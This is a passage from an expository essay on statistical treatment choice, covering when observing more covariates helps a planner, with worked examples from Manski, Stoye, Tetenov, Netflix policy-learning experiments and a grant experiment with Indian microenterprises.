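The most serious statistical objection is that medical records may understate illness in some groups. Suppose Black and White patients each make up half of a population and have the same 14 per cent risk of a disease. Doctors diagnose every case among White patients but only 60 per cent of cases among Black patients, because Black patients have less access to testing. The recorded risk is 14 per cent for White patients and 8.4 per cent for Black patients. If the model omits race, the estimated risk for everyone is the average, 11.2 per cent, and all patients correctly receive aggressive treatment. If the model includes race, Black patients receive surveillance instead, which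 lowers their welfare from .90 to .86 and the population mean by .02.

This is consistent with the conclusion of Manski and his co-authors, which assumes that the doctor knows the true risks, but that conclusion may not apply to a model fitted to such records. Leaving race out does not reliably fix the problem. If the true risk were 11 per cent in both groups, the recorded risks would be 11 and 6.6 per cent, averaging 8.8 per cent. A model without race would recommend surveillance for everyone, while one with race would at least treat White patients correctly. Better records would improve both models.

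Other objections would remain even if the records were perfect. Two patients who are alike in every recorded respect except race may receive different care, which some people consider wrong whatever its effect on average health. Supporters can reply that ignoring a real difference in risk also treats patients unequally, because it gives some patients care that suits others better. In the example with a gain of .0006, stigma or any other harm from using race would outweigh the benefit if it were equivalent to more than .0006 per patient.

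The gain from using race also depends on what else the doctor can observe. Race may predict illness because it is associated with income, diet, ancestry or exposure to pollution. If the doctor can measure the relevant causes directly, race may add nothing, just as age adds nothing in the invented population once the planner sees the marker. Collecting those measurements costs money, but it could provide most of the benefit without treating patients differently by race.

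## When the conditional means are not known

Observing more covariates can lower the mean outcome if the planner does not know the conditional means. A finer covariate makes better rules available but also worse ones, and the planner may be unable to tell them apart.

### Better rules and worse rules

The worst possible rule gives each group the treatment with the lowest conditional mean. In his 1998 paper, Manski shows that the mean outcome of this rule cannot rise, and may fall, when the planner observes more:

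E{min over t of E[y(t)|x]} ≤ E{min over t of E[y(t)|w(x)]}.

The minimum is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality now runs in the opposite direction. In the invented population, the worst a planner who observes nothing can do is give everyone A, for a recovery rate of .55. A planner who sees age could give A to the young and B to the old, for a rate of .525. A planner who also sees the marker could give every group the wrong drug.

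**Recovery rates under the worst and best singleton rules**

| Planner observes | Worst rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .550 | .575 |
| Age | .525 | .600 |
| Age and marker | .475 | .650 |

With two treatments, the worst rule loses exactly as much as the best rule gains. A planner who picked a singleton rule at random would cure 56.25 per cent of patients on average in all three cases, but covariates would make the result less predictable.

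The planner can still ignore the new covariate, but would then give up any gain from using it. Without knowing the conditional means, the planner cannot tell whether using it would help.

### What a Bayesian planner expects

A Bayesian planner can assign probabilities to the possible conditional means, average over them, and choose the treatment with the highest expected mean in each group. By Good's theorem, this planner expects to do at least as well with the covariate as without it.

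Suppose a planner sees only the marker and knows the overall recovery rates, .55 for A and .575 for B. The planner considers two possibilities that both fit these rates. In the first, which is the truth, B is better for patients with the marker (.65 against .45) and A is better for the rest (.65 against .50). The second swaps the two groups' rates.

If the planner gives the false possibility a probability of .8, A seems better for patients with the marker (.61 against .53) and B seems better for the rest (.62 against .49). The planner expects that assigning treatments this way will cure .615 of patients, .04 more than giving everyone B. It actually cures .475, .10 less than giving everyone B.

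Good's theorem concerns only what the planner expects, so this does not contradict it. Manski objects that Bayesian arguments about rational procedure leave out the question that matters most to the planner, "How well does the rule perform?" A Bayesian can answer that the planner has to choose somehow, and that a prior based on good evidence will usually help. A planner who thought the two possibilities equally likely would give everyone B and lose nothing.

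### The Perry Preschool Project

Without a prior, a planner can still eliminate any dominated rule, meaning one that is never better than some other rule and sometimes worse than it. Manski uses a well-known experiment to show how much eliminating dominated rules can achieve.

The Perry Preschool Project began in 1962 in Ypsilanti, Michigan. It gave intensive educational and social services to a random sample of low-income Black children and no special services to a second sample. By age 19, 67 per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second had graduated from high school. Manski sets sampling error aside by treating these rates as exact.

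He then imagines a social worker who wants to maximise the graduation rate and can see whether each child has an intact two-parent family. The social worker knows the experiment's overall results but not the results by family type. There are four singleton rules: preschool for everyone, for no one, only for children from intact families, or only for the others. The experiment gives the graduation rates under the first two rules, and the rate is lower with preschool for no one, so that rule is dominated.

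If half of the children have intact families, each of the two rules that split children by family could produce a graduation rate anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent. The extremes occur together, for example with these graduation rates:

| | No preschool | Preschool |
|---|---|---|
| Intact families | .98 | .34 |
| Other families | 0 | 1 |
| All children | .49 | .67 |

Here, giving preschool only to children from other families produces a rate of .5 × .98 + .5 × 1 = .99. Giving it only to children from intact families produces .5 × .34 + .5 × 0 = .17. If the two kinds of family swapped rates, the two rules would swap results, but the experimental data would be the same. Neither of these rules is dominated, and giving preschool to everyone is not dominated either.

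Giving everyone preschool is the cautious choice because it guarantees 67 per cent. It could fall short of the best rule by up to 32 percentage points, but either splitting rule could fall short by up to 82.

The social worker can conclude more if one kind of family is rare. Suppose 10 per cent of children have intact families. Of 1,000 children, 670 would graduate with preschool. At most 100 of these come from intact families, so at least 570 of the other 900 children would graduate. Without preschool, no more than 490 of those 900 would graduate. Preschool is therefore better on average for children from non-intact families, even though the experiment recorded nothing about families.

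Under Manski's bounds, giving preschool only to children from intact families produces a rate between .39 and .59. This rule is dominated, because giving preschool to all children produces a rate of .67. Giving it only to children from other families produces a rate between .57 and .77, which could be above or below .67, so the social worker cannot tell whether children from intact families should get preschool too.

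The same calculation works whenever the smaller group's share is less than the difference between the two overall rates, which is 18 percentage points here. A large enough overall effect can show which treatment is better for both groups. If preschool had raised graduation from 10 to 90 per cent and the groups were equally large, preschool would have to be better for both.

The experiment alone does not rule out these extreme rates, although few people would expect preschool to cut graduation from 98 to 34 per cent in any group. A social worker who dismisses them relies on an assumption about how much the effect of preschool can differ between families.

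### Choosing by subgroup or by the overall rate

Researchers could remove this ambiguity by recording subjects' covariates and reporting results for each group. The planner would then face a different problem, because each group's results would come from only part of the sample.

Manski's 1999 working paper compares two ways to use the results of a randomised trial. Under the subgroup rule (his "conditional success rule"), the planner gives each group the treatment with the best observed average outcome in that group. Under the overall rule (his "unconditional success rule"), the planner gives everyone the treatment with the best average outcome in the whole sample. The subgroup rule can match treatments to people, but chance variation in the sample affects it more.

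In very small samples, which rule does better may depend little on how useful the covariate is. Manski gives an example with two equally large groups and one subject for each combination of group and treatment. The old treatment always produces an outcome of .6, and the new one produces either 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure). Under the subgroup rule, a group gets the new treatment if its one subject on that treatment succeeds. Under the overall rule, everyone gets the new treatment only if both subjects on it succeed, since one success and one failure average .5, which is below .6.

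If the new treatment succeeds 80 per cent of the time in both groups, the subgroup rule has an expected outcome of .760 and the overall rule .728. If it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, the figures are .520 and .568. The covariate has no value in either case, because one treatment is better for everyone. The expected outcomes differ only because the planner is slower to adopt the new treatment under the overall rule.

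For larger samples, Manski derives a condition that guarantees the subgroup rule is better. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and each combination of group and treatment has n subjects. Let δ(x) be the difference between the two conditional means in group x.

1. The planner can choose wrongly for a group only if the worse treatment does at least as well in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, the probability of this is at most exp(−nδ(x)²).
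2. A wrong choice costs δ(x), so sampling error lowers the group's expected outcome by at most δ(x) · exp(−nδ(x)²).
3. Averaging over groups, the subgroup rule falls short of the optimised mean by at most Σ P(x) · δ(x) · exp(−nδ(x)²).
4. The overall rule gives everyone the same treatment, so it falls short of the optimised mean by at least the value of the covariate, V(x).

The subgroup rule is therefore better whenever

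Σ P(x) · δ(x) · exp(−nδ(x)²) < V(x).

The left side limits the damage from sampling error and shrinks quickly as n grows. The right side does not depend on the sample.

Manski illustrates the condition with two groups of equal size. One treatment is better in the first group and the other is better by the same amount in the second, so the treatments are equally good overall. The last column of the table gives the sample size at which the expected difference within a group reaches two standard errors, a common requirement for reporting subgroup results.

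**Subjects needed in each cell**

| Difference between treatments in each group | Value of the covariate | Enough for the subgroup rule to be better | Needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .05 | 70 | 196 |
| .20 | .10 | 18 | 48 |
| .30 | .15 | 8 | 20 |
| .40 | .20 | 5 | 10 |

The last entry in Manski's own table is 5, but his formula gives 10. In every row, researchers who waited for statistical significance would withhold results that could improve treatment. Where subjects' confidentiality allows, Manski recommends reporting results by covariate whenever there is reason to think the best treatment varies with the covariate.

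His illustration favours the subgroup rule, because a covariate is most valuable when the treatments tie overall. The condition is harder to meet in the invented population, where B is slightly better overall. Meeting it requires 27 patients per cell for the marker and 174 for age, which has smaller effects and a lower value.

The condition is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of bounded outcomes. The next table gives normal-approximation estimates of how well a planner would do on average after a trial with equal numbers from each of the four groups.

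**Approximate average recovery rate after a trial in the invented population**

| Patients on each drug | Choosing by overall rates | Choosing by marker | Choosing by age and marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | .565 | .629 | .620 |
| 100 | .566 | .644 | .634 |
| 400 | .569 | .650 | .646 |
| Means known exactly | .575 | .650 | .650 |

Even with 40 patients on each drug, using the marker is much better than ignoring it. Adding age lowers the recovery rate in all three trials, because the planner then divides the same patients into twice as many groups and makes more mistakes. The guarantee fails even though each trial is a perfect experiment on the right population.

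### Guarding against the largest regret

Manski's condition depends on the conditional means, which the planner does not know. The planner could estimate the means and put the estimates into the condition, but Manski points out that the usual justification for this comes from theory about very large samples. Applying it to a small sample "requires a leap of faith". A Bayesian could average over a prior, but Bayesian theory does not specify which prior to use.

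In his 2004 article, Manski avoids the problem by judging each rule by its maximum regret, its largest possible shortfall from the best rule. He derives a bound on maximum regret for rules that use different sets of covariates. He also gives sample sizes above which using more covariates is certain to lower maximum regret.

The 1999 bound can show why these sample sizes may be small. For any true difference δ, δ · exp(−nδ²) is at most about .43/√n, so the subgroup rule's maximum regret is no larger than that. The overall rule can do worse however large the sample is. For example, one treatment may always succeed in the first group and always fail in the second, while the other does the reverse. If the groups are equally large, giving everyone the same treatment then has a regret of .5. Judged by maximum regret, the subgroup rule is therefore better even with one subject per cell, where its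 bound is about .43.

That conclusion is hard to accept as practical advice, since it comes from guarding against a covariate that completely reverses the treatments' effects. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) applies the same reasoning to a covariate with many values, calculating maximum regret exactly instead of using bounds. If the planner assumes nothing about how outcomes in different groups are related, the minimax-regret rule chooses each group's treatment using only that group's data. As the number of groups grows, a smaller share of them has any data, and the planner ends up ignoring the trial.

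A covariate that varies continuously, such as exact blood pressure, is the extreme case, because no trial subject is likely to have the same value as the next patient. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, summarises Stoye's result that minimax regret then stays the same however large the sample is. A trial can show which drug is better on average, but if effects can vary without limit from one blood pressure to the next, that drug might be the worse choice for almost half of patients.

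A maximin planner, who looks only at the worst case, can also ignore all of the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that doing so is optimal for such a planner in a broad class of problems where data cannot determine the effects.

### Assuming that groups resemble one another

Most doctors would still use a trial in which no subject had exactly their patient's blood pressure, because they assume that patients with similar readings respond in similar ways. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls the result for unrestricted covariates "pathological" and limits how much a covariate can change the distribution of outcomes, so that evidence from one group narrows what can be true of another.

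For example, suppose a large trial on young patients finds that B's recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's. If each drug's recovery rate can differ by at most 3 points between young and old, the difference between the drugs can change by at most 6 points, so B must also be better for the old, by at least 4 points. If each rate can differ by up to 10 points, B could be anything from 10 points worse to 30 points better for the old, and the trial does not show which drug is better for them.

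The planner has to get the limit from somewhere other than the trial. In the invented population, B's recovery rate is 25 points lower among the old than among the young. A planner who relied on a limit of 3 points would give old patients B, although A is better for them.

Stoye's 2012 article treats unrepresentative experiments in the same way. Even a very large trial can be misleading if some subjects refuse their assigned treatment or the sample comes from an unusual part of the population. A planner who can put an upper bound on the distortion must again choose with incomplete knowledge of the means, and adding subjects will not solve this problem.

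### Restricting the set of rules

The planner can instead leave effects unrestricted and consider only fairly simple rules. Tetenov presents this approach, empirical welfare maximisation, which he developed with Toru Kitagawa. The planner uses the trial to estimate how well each permitted rule would do and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Tetenov argues that comparing a public policy with arbitrarily complicated rules is unreasonable. Governments often have to explain eligibility rules to the public, and may not be willing to help the rich while refusing the poor. Regret in this approach is therefore the shortfall from the best permitted rule. Its maximum is at most

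C · (M/κ) · √(v/n),

where n is the sample size, M is the range of possible outcomes, κ is the smallest probability with which the experiment assigned either treatment, C is a constant and v measures the complexity of the permitted rules. No method can make maximum regret shrink at a faster rate as the sample grows.

If the planner decides eligibility by a weighted score of the covariates, v is the number of covariates plus one. Going from two covariates to eleven raises v from 3 to 12, so the planner needs four times the sample to keep the same bound. More covariates can still improve the best permitted rule, but the bound does not show whether that improvement outweighs the added error.

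Tetenov applies the method to a US job-training experiment with 11,204 adult applicants, using years of education and previous earnings as covariates. The outcome is earnings over 30 months, and the average cost of offering training was $774 per person.

**Estimated gain per applicant from different ways of choosing whom to train**

| Rule | Share trained, ignoring cost | Gain | Share trained, after cost | Gain after cost |
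|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| One cutoff for each covariate | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Weighted score | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Flexible regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The flexible regression has the highest estimated gain, but it can fit more of the noise in the data, so its estimate is probably the most inflated. The evidence that even the weighted score improves on training everyone is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap heavily: $592 to $2,225 for the weighted score and $513 to $1,801 for training everyone.

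Restricting the rules also makes the standard easier to meet. If no weighted score can separate the people who should be treated from those who should not, a planner can have almost no regret relative to the best such score and still do much worse than the best rule overall.

### Weak signals in large experiments

Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* that whether more data eventually solves these problems depends on how the planner uses it. They study experiments by technology companies, which can include millions of users but test changes with very small effects. They divide users into K groups and assume that the effect in each group is about the same size as the standard error of its estimate. As the company gathers more data, it divides users more finely, so the estimate for each group remains as noisy as before.

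If nothing connects the groups, no rule can make worst-case regret vanish, however many groups and users there are. The smallest worst-case regret any rule can achieve is

max over t of t · Φ(−t/σ),

where σ is the largest standard error in any group, t ranges over the possible sizes of an effect, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here t is the cost of choosing wrongly for a group, and Φ(−t/σ) is the probability of doing so. The product is largest when effects are about three quarters of a standard error, which gives a regret of about .17 standard errors. Larger effects are easier to detect, and smaller ones cost less to get wrong.

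The best rule by this standard is the plain subgroup rule, which treats a group if its own estimated effect is positive. In Stoye's case the planner ends up ignoring the data, but here the planner uses it because every group has some data of its own.

The company can still learn how much the best rule would achieve without learning what that rule is, because errors in the individual groups partly cancel in an estimate of the total gain. But even if the company knows the standard errors exactly, the estimate's typical error shrinks only in proportion to log(log K)/log K, where K is the number of groups. That ratio falls from .33 with 100 groups to .19 with a million, so Koch and colleagues consider the estimate impractical.

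### Smoothing across similar groups

In his 1999 paper, Manski suggested studying rules intermediate between the two he compared that would make more use of covariates as the sample grew. Koch and colleagues develop such rules by smoothing, which means estimating each group's effect from its neighbours' data as well as its own. A planner might average the estimates within blocks of similar groups, or fit a smooth surface to all the estimates.

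Averaging over more neighbours reduces noise but blurs real differences. If effects change gradually with the covariates, the planner can balance these two errors, and regret then shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows. Koch and colleagues also show that the planner can choose the amount of smoothing by testing different amounts on held-out data.

The improvement is slow when there are many covariates. If the effect changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between groups, worst-case regret with d covariates shrinks in proportion to K raised to the power −1/(2 + d). Halving it requires 8 times as many groups with one covariate, 16 times with two and about 4,000 times with ten. Each group needs its own users, so the total sample has to grow in the same proportion.

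Koch and colleagues test smoothing in simulations with 100 equally large groups on a ten-by-ten grid. In one simulation, the effect rises linearly across the grid. In the other, it is highest near a central point and falls in every direction from there. In both simulations, the gain is zero whether everyone or no one is treated.

**Share of the attainable gain achieved in the simulations**

| Rule | Straight-line effect | Curved effect |
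|---|---|---|
| Each group's own estimate | 27% | 14% |
| Flat surface | 88% | 8% |
| Curved surface, 9 parameters | 72% | 46% |
| Curved surface, 25 parameters | 50% | 30% |

When the effect is curved, a planner who relies on each group's own estimate chooses wrongly for 45 per cent of groups, only slightly better than tossing a coin. The best smoothing method achieves more than three times as much of the attainable gain. Fitting a flat surface is the best method when the effect rises in a straight line, but when the effect is curved it is the worst, even compared with not smoothing.

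Koch and colleagues then apply the method to two experiments at Netflix, where three of the four authors work. They divide users into 100 groups by predicted engagement and length of subscription. The first experiment changed the training of the recommendation system to emphasise newer titles, with about 9.4 million users in the treatment group and 10.5 million in the control group. The second gave the system more information about newly launching titles, with about 4.7 million users in the treatment group and 10.7 million in the control group.

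Even with tens of thousands of users per group on each version, the separate estimates were very noisy. After smoothing, the estimates showed that the change in the first experiment worked better for highly engaged users with shorter subscriptions, and the change in the second worked better for less engaged users with longer ones. On data not used to choose the rules, the rules based on the smoothed estimates produced significantly more engagement than giving the change to everyone or to no one.

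These results are more convincing than the simulations because nobody designed the users' responses to be smooth. But they come from a favourable setting, with two covariates and millions of subjects. A clinical trial with a few hundred patients and twenty covariates would have to rely much more on assumptions about which patients are similar.

### Better measurement or more subjects

Some useful covariates, such as motivation or business skill, are hard to measure. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples*, asks when a planner with a limited budget should measure such a trait more accurately rather than recruit more subjects.

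He measures regret against a planner who sees the true trait and knows how everyone responds. If the actual planner ignores the trait, regret includes a loss that depends on how much treatment effects vary with it. If the planner uses a noisy measure, regret instead includes a loss that depends on the measurement error, and the extra covariate makes the rule harder to learn. Using the measure is therefore worthwhile if the trait strongly affects how people respond, the measurement is fairly accurate and the sample is large. More subjects make the rule easier to learn but do not correct the measurement error.

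Opocher applies this analysis to an experiment by Hussam, Rigol and Roth with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. The owners ranked others in their neighbourhood group on prospects such as future profits. A random third then received a grant of 6,000 rupees, about $100. Opocher uses part of the data to find the best cutoffs for age and education, with and without a cutoff for the average ranking, and evaluates the resulting rules on the rest. He repeats this for 2,000 random splits.

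**Average results over 2,000 splits**

| Rule for giving grants | Profits compared with no grants | Splits in which profits were lower than with no grants |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4% | 32% |
| Age and education | +5% | 22% |
| Age, education and ranking | +8% | 14% |

Adding the rankings raises average profits by about 3 per cent over the rule based on age and education. The splits all reuse the same owners, so 2,000 of them provide much less evidence than 2,000 separate experiments. The table also omits the option of giving everyone a grant. Since random grants raised profits on average, grants for everyone would probably have raised them further. The gain over random grants is therefore not the value of the covariates.

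Profits are about 1 per cent higher than with age and education alone when one person ranks each owner, and about 3 per cent higher when four people do. Opocher supposes that including an owner in the study costs $0.75 and each ranking costs $0.25. With $600, the best plan is to collect two rankings each for 480 owners, which produces about 2 per cent more profit than using 794 owners and no rankings. With $1,000, the best plan is four rankings each for 571 owners. If a ranking costs more than adding an owner, two rankings per owner are best at every budget he considers.

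The comparison is less informative at larger budgets because the data available for choosing a rule include at most 794 owners. With $1,000 and no rankings, a planner could afford more than 1,300 subjects, but Opocher's calculation still uses 794. The calculation therefore shows that rankings are worth having a smaller sample at the smallest budget, but it may exaggerate their advantage at larger budgets.
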